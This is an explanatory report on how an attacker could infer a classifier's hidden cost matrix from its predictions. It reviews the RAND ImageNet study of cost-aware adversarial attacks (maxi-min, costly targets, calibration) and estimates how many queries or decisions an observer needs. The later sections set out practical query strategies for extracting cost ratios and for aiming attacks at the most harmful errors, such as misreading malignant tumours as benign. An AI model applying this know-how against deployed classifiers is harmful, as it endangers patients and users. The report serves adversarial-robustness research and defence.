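# Inferring a classifier's hidden cost matrix from its outputs, and what that changes for attacks

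## What a cost matrix is and what a classifier's outputs show

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs (e-mails, X-rays, card payments) into a fixed set of classes. In most uses, some mistakes do more harm than others. For example, a spam filter that deletes a job offer does more harm than one that lets an advertisement through. Cost-sensitive classification is the part of machine learning that takes these differences into account. It uses a cost matrix, a table of numbers showing how bad each kind of mistake is. The classifier's owner chooses these numbers, and outsiders often have no access to them. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) asked whether an attacker could infer the numbers from the classifier's predictions and use them to do more damage.

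### From probabilities to predictions

Many classifiers first compute a posterior, which is the probability that the model gives to each class for one input. p(B|x) is the probability that input x belongs to class B. The classifier then usually applies the maximum-probability rule, which predicts the most likely class and treats all mistakes alike.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the alternative on which the RAND paper builds. Let C(A,B) be the cost of predicting class A when the true class is B, so that the rows of the table stand for predictions and the columns for true classes. The expected cost of predicting A for input x is then

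Σ_B C(A,B) · p(B|x)

The expected cost of predicting class A is the sum, over every class the input might belong to, of that class's probability times the cost of predicting A when that class is correct. The minimum-cost rule calculates this sum for every possible prediction and picks the class with the lowest total. If every mistake costs the same and correct answers cost nothing, this rule always agrees with the rule that picks the most probable class. Otherwise the two can differ. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

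*Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, 2000) compares two mistakes a spam filter can make, blocking a legitimate message and letting a spam message through. How much worse the first mistake is depends on what happens to blocked messages. If the filter deletes them, Androutsopoulos and colleagues thought a ratio of 999 to 1 reasonable. If it returns them to the sender with a request to resend to another address, the ratio falls to 9 to 1, and if it only flags suspicious mail, the two mistakes are about equally bad.

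Suppose a filter gives a message an 80% chance of being spam (the 80% and the calculations that follow are the author's own). If blocking a legitimate message costs 9 times as much as letting spam through, blocking this message has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and letting it through has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The filter lets the message through, although it is probably spam. If the two errors cost the same, the filter would block the message, since 0.2 is less than 0.8. At 999 to 1, it would let the message through, as it does at 9 to 1. An observer who saw the 80% and the decision to let the message through could therefore rule out equal costs, but could not tell whether the ratio was 9 to 1 or 999 to 1.

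With three classes, the prediction with the lowest expected cost can be much less probable than the most likely class. Hartnett and colleagues illustrate the minimum-cost rule with the matrix below. They don't name the classes, but their motivating example was tumour diagnosis, so a natural reading is that two of the classes are benign tumours and one is malignant.

| Predicted class | True class: benign type 1 | True class: benign type 2 | True class: malignant |
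|---|---|---|---|
| Benign type 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Benign type 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Malignant | 3 | 3 | 0 |

For an image with a posterior of 60% for benign type 1, 15% for benign type 2 and 25% for malignant (again the author's own numbers), predicting benign type 1 has an expected cost of 0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.65. Predicting benign type 2 has an expected cost of 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.10, and predicting malignant 0.60 × 3 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.25. The minimum-cost rule therefore predicts malignant, even though the posterior for that class is only 25%.

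Writing down a cost matrix is harder than applying one. Hartnett and colleagues point out that missing a malignant tumour is clearly worse than raising a false alarm, but that it is much less clear whether it is ten, a hundred or a thousand times worse. Elkan found an error in the matrix that came with a widely circulated German credit dataset. The matrix assigned the bank a cost of 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted. A refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash in both cases, so the two entries should be equal. Anyone who infers a matrix from a classifier's predictions can therefore recover at most the costs that the classifier acts on, which may poorly reflect the harm its owner would suffer.

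The minimum-cost rule also relies on the posterior being right. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the true frequencies, so that about 80% of the inputs to which it gives an 80% probability of some class belong to that class. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, note that modern neural networks tend to be over-confident and boosted trees under-confident. A model's owner can either correct the probabilities or leave them alone and move the decision threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that in two-class problems both repairs lead to identical decisions, provided that the true frequency of a class never falls as its stated probability rises.

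Because of that equivalence, an observer can't tell from a filter's decisions alone how its owner weighs the two kinds of error. Suppose the filter blocks mail only when its stated probability of spam is above 90%. The owner may consider losing a legitimate message nine times as bad as letting a spam message through. Or the owner may consider the two equally bad, but have noticed that only half the messages rated at 90% turn out to be spam.

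### Where the costs sit

In the simplest arrangement, the model computes the posterior without using the costs, and a final step combines those probabilities with the matrix to pick the class with the lowest expected cost. Hartnett and colleagues built their cost-sensitive classifiers this way. Elkan also recommends training the classifier on the data as they are, then computing decisions from its probability estimates. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that this lets the matrix's owner change the costs without retraining, and that it works even when the model belongs to someone else and the owner can reach it only through an API (an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs). Because the matrix affects only the labels, an owner who publishes posteriors but keeps the decisions private reveals nothing about the costs.

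Costs can also enter during training. Engineers may put heavier weights on some classes in the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, or they may duplicate some training examples and discard others. The model then leans towards the expensive classes by itself. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, derive what class weights do to the standard loss. If the true probability of class y is q_y and its weight is w_y, the best output for the model is no longer q_y but

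w_y q_y / Σ_k w_k q_k

where the sum runs over all classes. Their main example is pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a weight of 99 on pneumonia and 1 on everything else. An X-ray with a real 1% chance of pneumonia then gets a stated probability of 50%, because 99 × 0.01 equals 1 × 0.99 (author's arithmetic). If the hospital now applies the maximum-probability rule to these inflated figures, the prediction flips to pneumonia exactly where the minimum-cost rule would have flipped it on honest ones.

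The label and the posterior therefore agree, and an observer who compares them would see what looks like an ordinary classifier with no costs. The evidence of costs is the gap between the stated 50% probability of illness and the actual rate of one patient in a hundred. The observer needs cases with known diagnoses to find it.

Real training only approximates the formula. Autor and colleagues found that the weights also weakened what the network learned about the images. Across five runs, the average weighted loss on test X-rays was 0.805 with weighted training, against 0.749 when they trained without weights and adjusted the outputs afterwards. That supports Elkan's advice, though the advice doesn't hold for every kind of model. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-consistency* (2025) gives an example with a linear model, which separates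 two classes with a straight line. The slope of the best line depends on the costs. Adjusting the decision afterwards can shift the line but not change its slope, so only training with the costs can get the slope right. For a simple model like this, the costs may therefore show in which inputs fall on each side of the line, as well as in the stated probabilities.

The remaining possibility is that the model doesn't use costs at all, and the owner uses them only to evaluate its errors. For example, a hospital might always predict the most likely class and add up the harm from its errors later. Hartnett and colleagues included such a defender in their experiments, alongside cost-sensitive ones. Changing the matrix would not change this classifier's outputs, so nobody can recover the matrix by observing them. An outsider may still guess that hospitals especially want to avoid missing cancers,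 but that guess comes from knowledge of hospitals.

### What an outsider sees

A query is an input that someone sends to a classifier to observe its output. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes systems that return only labels from those that also return confidence scores. An outsider who cannot send queries may have only published error rates. The table, which the author derived from the minimum-cost rule, lists what an outsider could in principle learn about a cost matrix from each kind of output.

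| What the observer sees | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Label only | Which inputs fall on each side of a decision; turning this into costs takes a separate estimate of the posterior |
| Label with the score of the predicted class | With two classes, the same as the full posterior; with K classes, a score below 1/K proves that the likeliest class did not win |
| Label with the full posterior | For each rejected class, an inequality: predicting it would have cost at least as much as the prediction made |
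| Aggregate error rates | Which mistakes the owner tolerates, mixed up with how common and how difficult each class is |

When a classifier uses the minimum-cost rule, its label depends on both the posterior and the hidden cost matrix, so the label and posterior together reveal something about the matrix that neither reveals alone. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of what attackers know about the image classifiers they attack, instead defines the label as the class with the highest score, which anyone with the scores can compute. In the spam example, the 80% figure alone is compatible with any costs. Because the message also went through, we can infer that blocking a legitimate message costs at least four times as much as passing a spam message, since 0.2 times the ratio of those costs must be at least 0.8.

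### What an attacker can do

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier misclassifies it. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. The choice of target matters a lot when costs are unequal. In the tumour matrix above, an attack that passes off a malignant tumour as benign costs the defender 10, while one that passes off one benign type as the other costs 1.

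Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In NIST's terminology, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send queries. Many real situations fall between the two, and NIST calls these gray-box.

In a common black-box method, the attacker trains a surrogate model to use in place of the classifier it cannot inspect. The attacker builds adversarial examples against the surrogate and submits them to the real classifier, where they often also work. The surrogate can also help infer costs by estimating the posterior when the real classifier returns only labels. Any error in the surrogate's probabilities then causes an error in the inferred costs.

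Hartnett and colleagues observe that in cost-sensitive problems, an attacker may or may not know the cost matrix. An attacker could have a complete copy of the network and still not know the matrix if the owner applies the costs in a separate step. In their experiments, they assumed that the attacker knew it. They acknowledged how much this assumes, and suggested that future work study what happens when the attacker knows the matrix only imperfectly. They also suggested asking whether an attacker could "learn to infer the cost-matrix by observing the classifier predictions" to build better attacks.

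That sentence contains two questions. The first is whether the outputs determine the matrix, or at least narrow it down. The second is whether knowing the matrix lets an attacker do more damage. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the other. An attacker might recover a hospital's matrix to two decimal places and find that it only confirms the obvious target, which is to get a malignant tumour classified as benign. An owner who keeps the costs out of the model reveals nothing about them, but still incurs them in full whenever an attack succeeds.

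## The 2019 ImageNet study: what knowing the matrix is worth to an attacker

Hartnett and colleagues gave an attacker the defender's exact cost matrix and measured how much the defender's average cost rose, compared with attacks that used the matrix less or not at all. They left open whether an attacker could infer the matrix.

### Classes, costs and networks

The experiments used ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A full cost matrix would have 999,000 entries besides the zeros for correct answers. Hartnett and colleagues reduced it to four numbers. They labelled 100 classes "sensitive", to represent malignant tumours, and the other 900 "insensitive", to represent benign ones.

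| Mistake | Cost |
|---|---|
| Mistaking one insensitive class for another | 1 |
| Mistaking one sensitive class for another | 2 |
| Predicting a sensitive class for an insensitive image (false alarm) | 5 |
| Predicting an insensitive class for a sensitive image (miss) | 200 |

The researchers describe the cost values as mostly arbitrary, but they avoided two extremes. If missing a sensitive class cost vastly more than any other error, a minimum-cost classifier would always predict a sensitive class. If the costs were nearly equal, it would behave like a classifier with no costs. They also shuffled the ImageNet labels before dividing them into sensitive and insensitive classes, so the split doesn't depend on how similar the classes are. For example, one breed of dog may be sensitive and a very similar breed insensitive.

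The matrix still penalizes errors so heavily that the best network in the study, using the maximum-probability rule and without an attack, did worse than a classifier that always predicts the same sensitive class. The network's average cost was 6.47, while the constant classifier's would be about 4.70 (author's calculation, from ImageNet's 50 validation images per class).

Hartnett and colleagues took three networks that other researchers had already trained and released: ResNeXt-101, ResNet-152 Denoise and ResNet-152 Baseline. All three had gone through adversarial training, which means that their training data included adversarial examples, and they classified between 62% and 68% of unaltered images correctly. The attacker could change each colour value of each pixel by at most 16, which is about 6% of the range if values run from 0 to 255 as usual. Every attack started from a random point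 within that limit and then took ten steps of the form

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ℓ(x)) )

Here ℓ is the objective the attacker tries to maximize. The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises ℓ. The attacker moves every value by α = 1.6 in that direction, and Π brings any value beyond the limit back within it. The attacks differ only in the choice of ℓ.

### The two objectives

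In a targeted attack on a wrong class T, the objective is

ℓ(x) = log p(T|x)

Hartnett and colleagues ran two versions of this attack. One drew T at random, which requires no knowledge of the matrix. The other chose a T that would be especially costly for the defender, so the attacker needs to know the image's true class and which wrong prediction costs most, but not how much it costs. Under this matrix, the list of sensitive classes is enough.

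The maxi-min attack was new, and as far as Hartnett and colleagues knew it was the first attack designed to raise the defender's cost directly. Its objective is the expected cost of the defender's cheapest available prediction:

ℓ(x) = min_A Σ_B C(A,B) · p(B|x)

To compute this, the attacker needs every entry of the matrix, up to a common factor. The image's true class doesn't appear in the formula, so the attacker doesn't have to know it.

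The maxi-min objective is largest at the posterior where all predictions have the same expected cost. For the ImageNet matrix, that posterior is nearly flat, with about 2% of the probability on the 100 sensitive classes together, and its expected cost is 4.94 (author's calculation). A targeted attack that fully succeeds on a sensitive image gives the defender a cost of 200. Hartnett and colleagues compared the same two figures for their three-class matrix, 2.4 and 10, and concluded that maxi-min should do less damage than an attack with well-chosen targets whenever the attacker can fully solve both optimisation problems. In practice attackers rarely can, so maxi-min could still do more damage.

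### Results when the attacker has the network

In the white-box experiments, Hartnett and colleagues built the attacks on ResNeXt-101 and tested them on the same network. Each row of the table is an average over 50,000 images.

| Attack | Maximum-probability rule: accuracy | Maximum-probability rule: average cost | Minimum-cost rule: accuracy | Minimum-cost rule: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
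| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random targets | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Costly targets | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Maxi-min | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

Choosing costly targets gained the attacker almost nothing over choosing random ones, which surprised Hartnett and colleagues. Part of the reason is that random targets were already costly. If the image is sensitive, about 90% of the wrong classes are insensitive, and misclassifying the image as any of them has a cost of 200, so a random target usually produces the worst mistake. Even if every attack succeeded, the average cost would be 24.5 with costly targets and 19.3 with random ones, a difference of 27% (author's calculation).

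Maxi-min did much better. Against the maximum-probability rule, it caused fewer errors than random targets did, but the average cost was 65% higher. More of its errors must therefore have been misses, which cost 200 each. The accuracy and average cost imply that the classifier gave an insensitive label to between 61% and 70% of the sensitive images under maxi-min, compared with between 32% and 42% under random targets (author's bounds).

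The shape of the objective may explain this, though that is this report's interpretation and Hartnett and colleagues did not test it. For an insensitive image, shifting about two percentage points of probability to sensitive classes brings the objective close to its maximum, because each point is multiplied by 200. The most likely class often doesn't change, so the label remains correct. To do the same for a sensitive image, the attacker has to move nearly all the probability to insensitive classes. One of them then becomes the most likely class, and the defender incurs a cost of 200.

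Against the minimum-cost rule, maxi-min targeting caused only 19% more cost than random targeting. The two rules differ even more in absolute terms. Knowing the matrix let the attacker add 5.50 in cost per image against the maximum-probability rule, but only 0.56 against the minimum-cost rule. The defender had more to gain from the matrix than the attacker did, since switching from the maximum-probability rule to the minimum-cost rule cut the cost caused by a maxi-min attack from 13.94 to 3.50 per image.

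The whole 65% can't be credited to knowledge of the matrix, however. The three networks had been adversarially trained to resist targeted attacks, and maxi-min is a different kind of attack. The comparison also changes both the attacker's knowledge and the form of the objective. A cleaner test would run maxi-min again with all costs set equal, which requires no secret information because the attack then only lowers the probability of the most likely class. Hartnett and colleagues didn't run this test, so nobody knows how much of the gain would have remained.

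### Results when the attacker has a different network

For the black-box experiments, Hartnett and colleagues submitted the same altered images to the two ResNet-152 networks, so ResNeXt-101 served as a surrogate. The attacker still had the full cost matrix.

| Defending network and rule | No attack | Random targets | Costly targets | Maxi-min | Maxi-min compared with random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
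| Denoise, maximum-probability | 7.22 | 8.80 | 8.87 | 11.68 | +33% |
| Denoise, minimum-cost | 2.68 | 2.98 | 3.07 | 3.66 | +23% |
| Baseline, maximum-probability | 7.73 | 9.47 | 9.48 | 12.03 | +27% |
| Baseline, minimum-cost | 2.91 | 3.24 | 3.29 | 3.99 | +23% |

The attacks transferred well. Against the minimum-cost rule, maxi-min added about as much cost to the Denoise and Baseline networks (0.98 and 1.08) as to the network it was built on (1.12). Against the maximum-probability rule, it added 4.46 and 4.30, about 40% less than the white-box attack's 7.47.

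The rest of this paragraph is the author's inference from these numbers about whether the matrix would be worth inferring. Knowing the matrix helped most against the maximum-probability rule, but that rule's labels reveal nothing about it, so an attacker would have to learn it some other way, such as from knowledge of the defender's business. A minimum-cost defender's labels do reveal something about the matrix, but an attacker who learned it from them would gain less. The difference between the two defenders is large in the white-box results (65% against 19%) and smaller in the black-box results (33% or 27% against 23%). An outsider who is still trying to infer costs is more likely to be in the black-box position.

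### Calibration

Both the minimum-cost rule and the maxi-min objective depend on the exact probabilities, so Hartnett and colleagues asked what happens when either side corrects them. They used temperature scaling. A network produces a raw score z_A for each class, and the usual formula turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a number T first:

p_T(A|x) = exp(z_A/T) / Σ_B exp(z_B/T)

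A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. Neither changes the order of the classes, so the most probable label stays the same. Hartnett and colleagues chose T to minimise the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On 5,000 images held back for the purpose, T = 1.124 reduced this error from 0.055 to 0.016. They used the other 45,000 images to measure the effect on costs.

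With no attack, calibration lowered the minimum-cost classifier's accuracy from 61.2% to 57.5% and barely changed its average cost, which went from 2.38 to 2.35. A likely reason is that flatter probabilities give the sensitive classes a little more weight, so the classifier raises more false alarms but misses fewer sensitive images.

When the classifier was under attack, the effect depended on the attacker. The table gives the defender's average cost for each combination. Hartnett and colleagues treated these costs as the payoffs of a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. The "calibrated" columns are for attackers who used calibrated probabilities to build their attacks.

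| Defender | Random | Random, calibrated | Costly | Costly, calibrated | Maxi-min | Maxi-min, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-probability, calibrated or not | 8.44 | 8.43 | 8.45 | 8.45 | 13.94 | 13.97 |
| Minimum-cost, uncalibrated | 2.94 | 2.95 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Minimum-cost, calibrated | 3.21 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.38 | **3.39** |

The bold entry is the game's only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a pair of fixed choices from which neither side can gain by changing alone. The attacker uses calibrated maxi-min, which is the best attack in every row. The defender uses the calibrated minimum-cost rule, which is the best reply to that attack but not to targeted ones.

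The same table shows how much the matrix is worth to an attacker. Without it, the attacker could use only the attacks in the two random columns, and the defender's best choice would be the uncalibrated minimum-cost rule, at an average cost of 2.95. With it, the average cost is 3.39, so the matrix is worth 0.44 per image, or 15%, when both sides play well (author's calculation). Part of that increase comes from the defender's switch to calibrated probabilities. Once the defender has switched, maxi-min produces an average cost only 5% higher than random targets do, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two figures overlap slightly.

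Whether to calibrate therefore depends on what the defender thinks the attacker knows. Suppose the attacker calibrates and uses maxi-min if the matrix has leaked, and uses random targets if it hasn't. Calibrating lowers the defender's cost by 0.77 in the first case and raises it by 0.27 in the second, so it helps on average if the chance of a leak is above about 26% (author's calculation). A hospital that is confident its matrix is secret would do better not to calibrate.

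### More steps

All the figures so far come from attacks of ten steps. On a smaller set of 10,000 images, Hartnett and colleagues ran the white-box attacks for up to 1,000 steps. In many cases the attacks became much stronger up to about 100 or 200 steps. In these longer runs, attacks aimed at costly targets beat attacks aimed at random targets in every comparison. Maxi-min remained far ahead of both against the maximum-probability rule, but against the minimum-cost rule it did worse relative to the targeted attacks than it had at ten steps.

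That loss is expected from the geometry of the objective. More steps bring an attacker closer to each objective's maximum, which for maxi-min is a posterior that leaves the minimum-cost defender undecided and for a targeted attack is a confident wrong answer. The confidence intervals were wide even with 10,000 images, and Hartnett and colleagues said that larger samples were beyond their computing resources. They also warned that the equilibrium might change with the strength of the attack, and these results give a reason to expect that. If targeted attacks do overtake maxi-min, the attacker needs much less information, because a costly target can be picked from a list of sensitive classes without any of the four numbers.

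### What the labels would have leaked

The four numbers in the matrix make it easy to work out what a minimum-cost defender would have given away. The calculations here are the author's. Suppose an image's posterior puts all its weight on two classes, a sensitive one with probability s and an insensitive one with probability 1 − s. Predicting the insensitive class has an expected cost of 200s, and predicting the sensitive class 5(1 − s). The two are equal when

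s = 5 / 205 ≈ 2.4%

The classifier outputs the sensitive class when s is above 2.4% and the insensitive class when it is below. At that threshold, the odds against the sensitive class are 40 to 1, the same as the ratio of 200 to 5. An observer can estimate this ratio without finding the exact threshold. If one image is labelled insensitive at s = 2% and another is labelled sensitive at s = 3%, the ratio lies between about 32 and 49.

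Other images would reveal the relative cost of confusing two insensitive classes. If the insensitive share of the probability is spread thinly over many classes, naming any one of them will probably be wrong even when the image is insensitive, which adds nearly 1 × (1 − s) to the expected cost of naming it. The decision then flips at s = 4/204, or about 2.0%, where the odds against a sensitive class are 50 to 1. By comparing these odds with the earlier 40 to 1, the observer learns that a false alarm costs five times as much as confusing two insensitive classes.

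The cost of confusing two sensitive classes is far harder to infer. When the sensitive share of the probability is spread over many classes, the decision flips when that share is 5/203, where the odds are 39.6 to 1 instead of 40 to 1. Detecting that difference would take probabilities accurate to a few hundredths of a percentage point. An attacker loses little by not knowing this cost, since causing a mistake with a cost of 2 is worth much less than causing one with a cost of 200.

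At these low probabilities, small errors in the posterior can cause large errors in the inferred cost ratio. If the defender applies the costs to calibrated probabilities (T = 1.124) but the observer reads the uncalibrated ones, the observer sees the label flip at about 1.6% and infers a ratio of 63 to 1. That ratio is off by more than half, even though the network was fairly well calibrated to begin with.

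An attacker who used that wrong ratio in a maxi-min attack wouldn't necessarily do worse. With the true ratio, a fully successful attack ends at the tie, with about 2% of the probability on sensitive classes. With 63 to 1, it ends at about 1.3%, and a defender who weighs the costs at 40 to 1 would predict an insensitive class for every image. Since a tenth of the images are really sensitive, the average cost would be about 21. If the attacker guessed too low, at 30 to 1, the attack would end at about 2.6%, and the defender would predict a sensitive class every time, at an average cost of about 4.7.

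The difference arises because maxi-min calculates expected cost from probabilities that the attacker has corrupted, which are no longer a good guide to what the image shows. Real ten-step attacks fall well short of this ideal, so the calculation doesn't predict the effect of a wrong matrix in practice. But it suggests that overestimating the cost of a miss could be the safer error for the attacker.

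### Later work

A search in October 2026 found no experiment that gives an attacker a wrong or inferred cost matrix and measures the result. The papers it found take the costs as known, and most are about defence. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) trained networks with guarantees against the highest-cost attacks. Hartnett and colleagues called that work complementary to their own. *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* (2021) combines a cost matrix with adversarial training. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, which doesn't cite the RAND paper, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the guarantees to larger networks and medical images. They set the cost of calling a malignant lesion benign at ten times that of the reverse error.

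*Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2022) comes closer to the costly-target attack. It picks pairs of true and target classes with probability proportional to their cost, then alters images of the true class to look like the target. The purpose is again defensive, since the altered images are added to the network's training data.

Two papers from 2021 show how an attacker might do without the defender's matrix. Both use a class hierarchy, a tree that groups similar classes together, to decide which mistakes are serious. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* introduces attacks that push the prediction far from the true class in the tree, and tests them on iNaturalist-H, a large collection of images with hierarchical labels. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* defines a hierarchical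 adversarial example as one that moves an image from one broad group to another, such as from animal to vehicle. The broad groups of its datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, are public, so an attacker who assumes that costs follow such groups has a rough matrix before sending any queries. In the RAND experiment this guess would have failed, because shuffling the labels removed any link between how similar two classes are and the cost of confusing them.

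In *Adversaries With Incentives*, Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) tested wrong beliefs held by the defender rather than the attacker. They trained defenders on right and wrong assumptions about what the attacker stands to gain, and found that wrong assumptions carried real but often manageable risks.

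## Two classes: reading one cost ratio from yes-or-no decisions

In the ImageNet example, the labels of two images were enough to place a cost ratio between about 32 and 49. Inverse decision theory generalizes this reasoning by working back from someone's decisions to the costs under which those decisions would have been best. Kalatu Davies (2005 thesis) and Swartz, Cox and colleagues (*Inverse decision theory*, 2006) developed it for medicine, where doctors may agree on a treatment but struggle to quantify the harms involved. They looked for the range of costs that would justify the standard care for precancerous cervical lesions.

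Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how many decisions an observer needs to see to infer the cost ratio. They wanted to help AI systems learn what people care about, and their running example is an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The same mathematics applies when the decision maker is a classifier that uses the minimum-cost rule and the observer wants to attack it.

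### Four costs, one free number

Call the two classes yes and no, and let q be the posterior of yes. For a spam filter, yes means spam, and a false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks. The minimum-cost rule predicts yes when

(1 − q) · C(yes,no) + q · C(yes,yes) ≤ (1 − q) · C(no,no) + q · C(no,yes)

Let F = C(yes,no) − C(no,no), which is how much more a false positive costs than a correct no. Let M = C(no,yes) − C(yes,yes), which is how much more a miss costs than a correct yes. The inequality then becomes (1 − q)F ≤ qM, or

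q ≥ c, where c = F / (F + M)

As long as mistakes cost more than correct answers, c lies between 0 and 1. The spam filter with a 9 to 1 ratio has c = 0.9, the one with a 999 to 1 ratio has c = 0.999, and a filter with equal costs has c = 0.5.

The table has four entries, but the decisions depend only on c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that any such table is equivalent to one with c for a false positive, 1 − c for a miss and zeros elsewhere. Elkan had made the same point twenty years earlier. An observer therefore can't learn the scale of the costs. A filter whose errors cost $9 and $1 makes the same decisions as one whose errors cost $9 million and $1 million. The observer also can't learn any cost that depends only on the true class, because the owner incurs it whatever the classifier predicts. With more classes, there are more numbers to recover.

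The flawed German credit matrix that Elkan criticised is an example. It has a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 5 for lending to a bad one. In a corrected matrix, every refusal costs nothing, and lending to a good customer costs −1 because the bank earns 1. With either matrix, the bank refuses a loan once the probability of default reaches 1/6 (author's calculation), so its decisions can't show which matrix it uses.

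An attacker choosing between the two kinds of error needs to know only c. A false positive does c/(1 − c) times as much damage as a miss, so it is the worse error whenever c is above 0.5.

### How many decisions an observer needs

Suppose an observer knows the posterior for every case and sees each decision. If the observer sorts the cases by posterior, all the noes come before all the yeses, and c lies in the gap between them. Any value in the gap fits the data equally well. Laidlaw and Russell show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every value in the gap is within ε of c if the number of decisions m satisfies

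m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

Here ε is the largest error the observer will accept, δ is the accepted probability of a larger error, and log is the natural logarithm. p_c measures how common borderline cases are. The posterior of a randomly drawn case must have a probability of at least p_c · ε of falling within ε above c, and at least the same probability of falling within ε below it. If the posteriors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1.

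In the proof, the chance that all m cases miss the strip above c is at most (1 − p_c · ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−m · p_c · ε). With m as large as the formula requires, this is at most δ/2, and the same holds for the strip below. If at least one case lands in each strip, the gap can't extend more than ε from c in either direction.

For ε = δ = 0.05 and p_c = 1, the formula gives about 74 decisions (the calculations in this subsection are the author's). If only one case in 2,000 lands in each strip, p_c is 0.01 and the observer needs about 7,400. For a spam filter that is nearly certain about most messages, the number would be closer to 7,400 than to 74.

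An error of 0.05 in c also matters much more for some filters than for others. The 9 to 1 filter's ratio could then be anywhere from about 6 to 1 to 19 to 1, while the 999 to 1 filter's could be anything above about 19 to 1. To narrow the second filter's ratio to between roughly 670 to 1 and 2,000 to 1, the observer needs ε = 0.0005, which takes about 7,400 decisions even when p_c is 1.

A cleverer method of estimation wouldn't help much in general. For any method, Laidlaw and Russell construct a decision problem in which the method misses c by at least ε, with probability above δ, whenever

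m < log(1/(2δ)) / (8 · p_c · ε)

With the same ε and δ, this limit is about 6 decisions for p_c = 1 and about 580 for p_c = 0.01, about 13 times fewer than the numbers that guarantee success. But both formulas depend on p_c and ε in the same way, so halving the error doubles the number of decisions in each.

If every case is certain, an observer can't reliably estimate c from any number of decisions. In Laidlaw and Russell's example, a traveller has a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. No government would quarantine this traveller, so the decision reveals nothing about how a government weighs public health against freedom of movement. Seeing how a government treats a traveller with symptoms and no test would be informative, because governments with different priorities would decide differently. Laidlaw and Russell prove that when every posterior is 0 or 1, any estimation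 method has some value of c that it misses by at least ε with probability at least one half. This holds for any ε below 1/4, however many decisions the observer sees. So someone who only watches a very accurate classifier, with nearly all its posteriors close to 0 or 1, learns little about its costs.

### Choosing the inputs

An attacker who can send queries can search for borderline cases instead of waiting for them. Laidlaw and Russell analyse only passive observation, so the search methods and numbers in this subsection are this report's own.

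Suppose the attacker can produce an input with any posterior. They start with 0.5. If the classifier predicts no, c must be above 0.5 and they try 0.75. If it predicts yes, they try 0.25. Each answer halves the interval that contains c. Against the 9 to 1 spam filter, the attacker's messages at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 get through, and the filter blocks the next two, at 0.9375 and 0.90625. After these five queries, the attacker knows that c is between 0.875 and 0.90625, so any value in that interval is within 0.05 of the true value. A passive observer would need between 74 and 7,400 decisions to guarantee the same precision, depending on p_c. For ε = 0.0005, halving takes 11 queries, however rare borderline cases are.

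Producing an input with a known posterior is the hard part. If the classifier returns its posterior along with the label, the attacker can keep altering a message until the posterior reaches the desired value. If it returns only labels, the attacker has to rely on a surrogate, which might give a message a 70% chance of being spam when the defender's model gives it 95%. Calibration doesn't rule this out, because it only describes averages over ordinary inputs, not messages built to score exactly 70%, perhaps by blending spam with a legitimate message.

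Some models give unreliable probabilities even for ordinary inputs. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features of an input as independent within each class, usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they tend to rank cases in the right order. With a surrogate like this, halving can still find the score at which the label flips, but the attacker can't turn that score into a cost ratio without knowing the true probability it corresponds to. If the surrogate also ranks some inputs wrongly, one misleading answer can send the search into the wrong half, and later queries won't correct the mistake. Sending several inputs at each step protects against scattered errors, but not against a surrogate whose probabilities are always too high.

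Using real messages is safer. An attacker with 7,400 of them can score them all on the surrogate without sending any, sort them by score, and query the filter with the middle one. Each label rules out half of the remaining messages, so 13 queries are enough to find where the labels change. If the surrogate's posteriors are right, those 13 labels give the same estimate as labels for all 7,400 messages.

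Laidlaw and Russell note that borderline questions are probably the hardest for a person to answer, yet nobody can determine the person's preferences precisely without them. But a classifier labels a borderline input as easily as any other.

### Decisions that don't fit a single threshold

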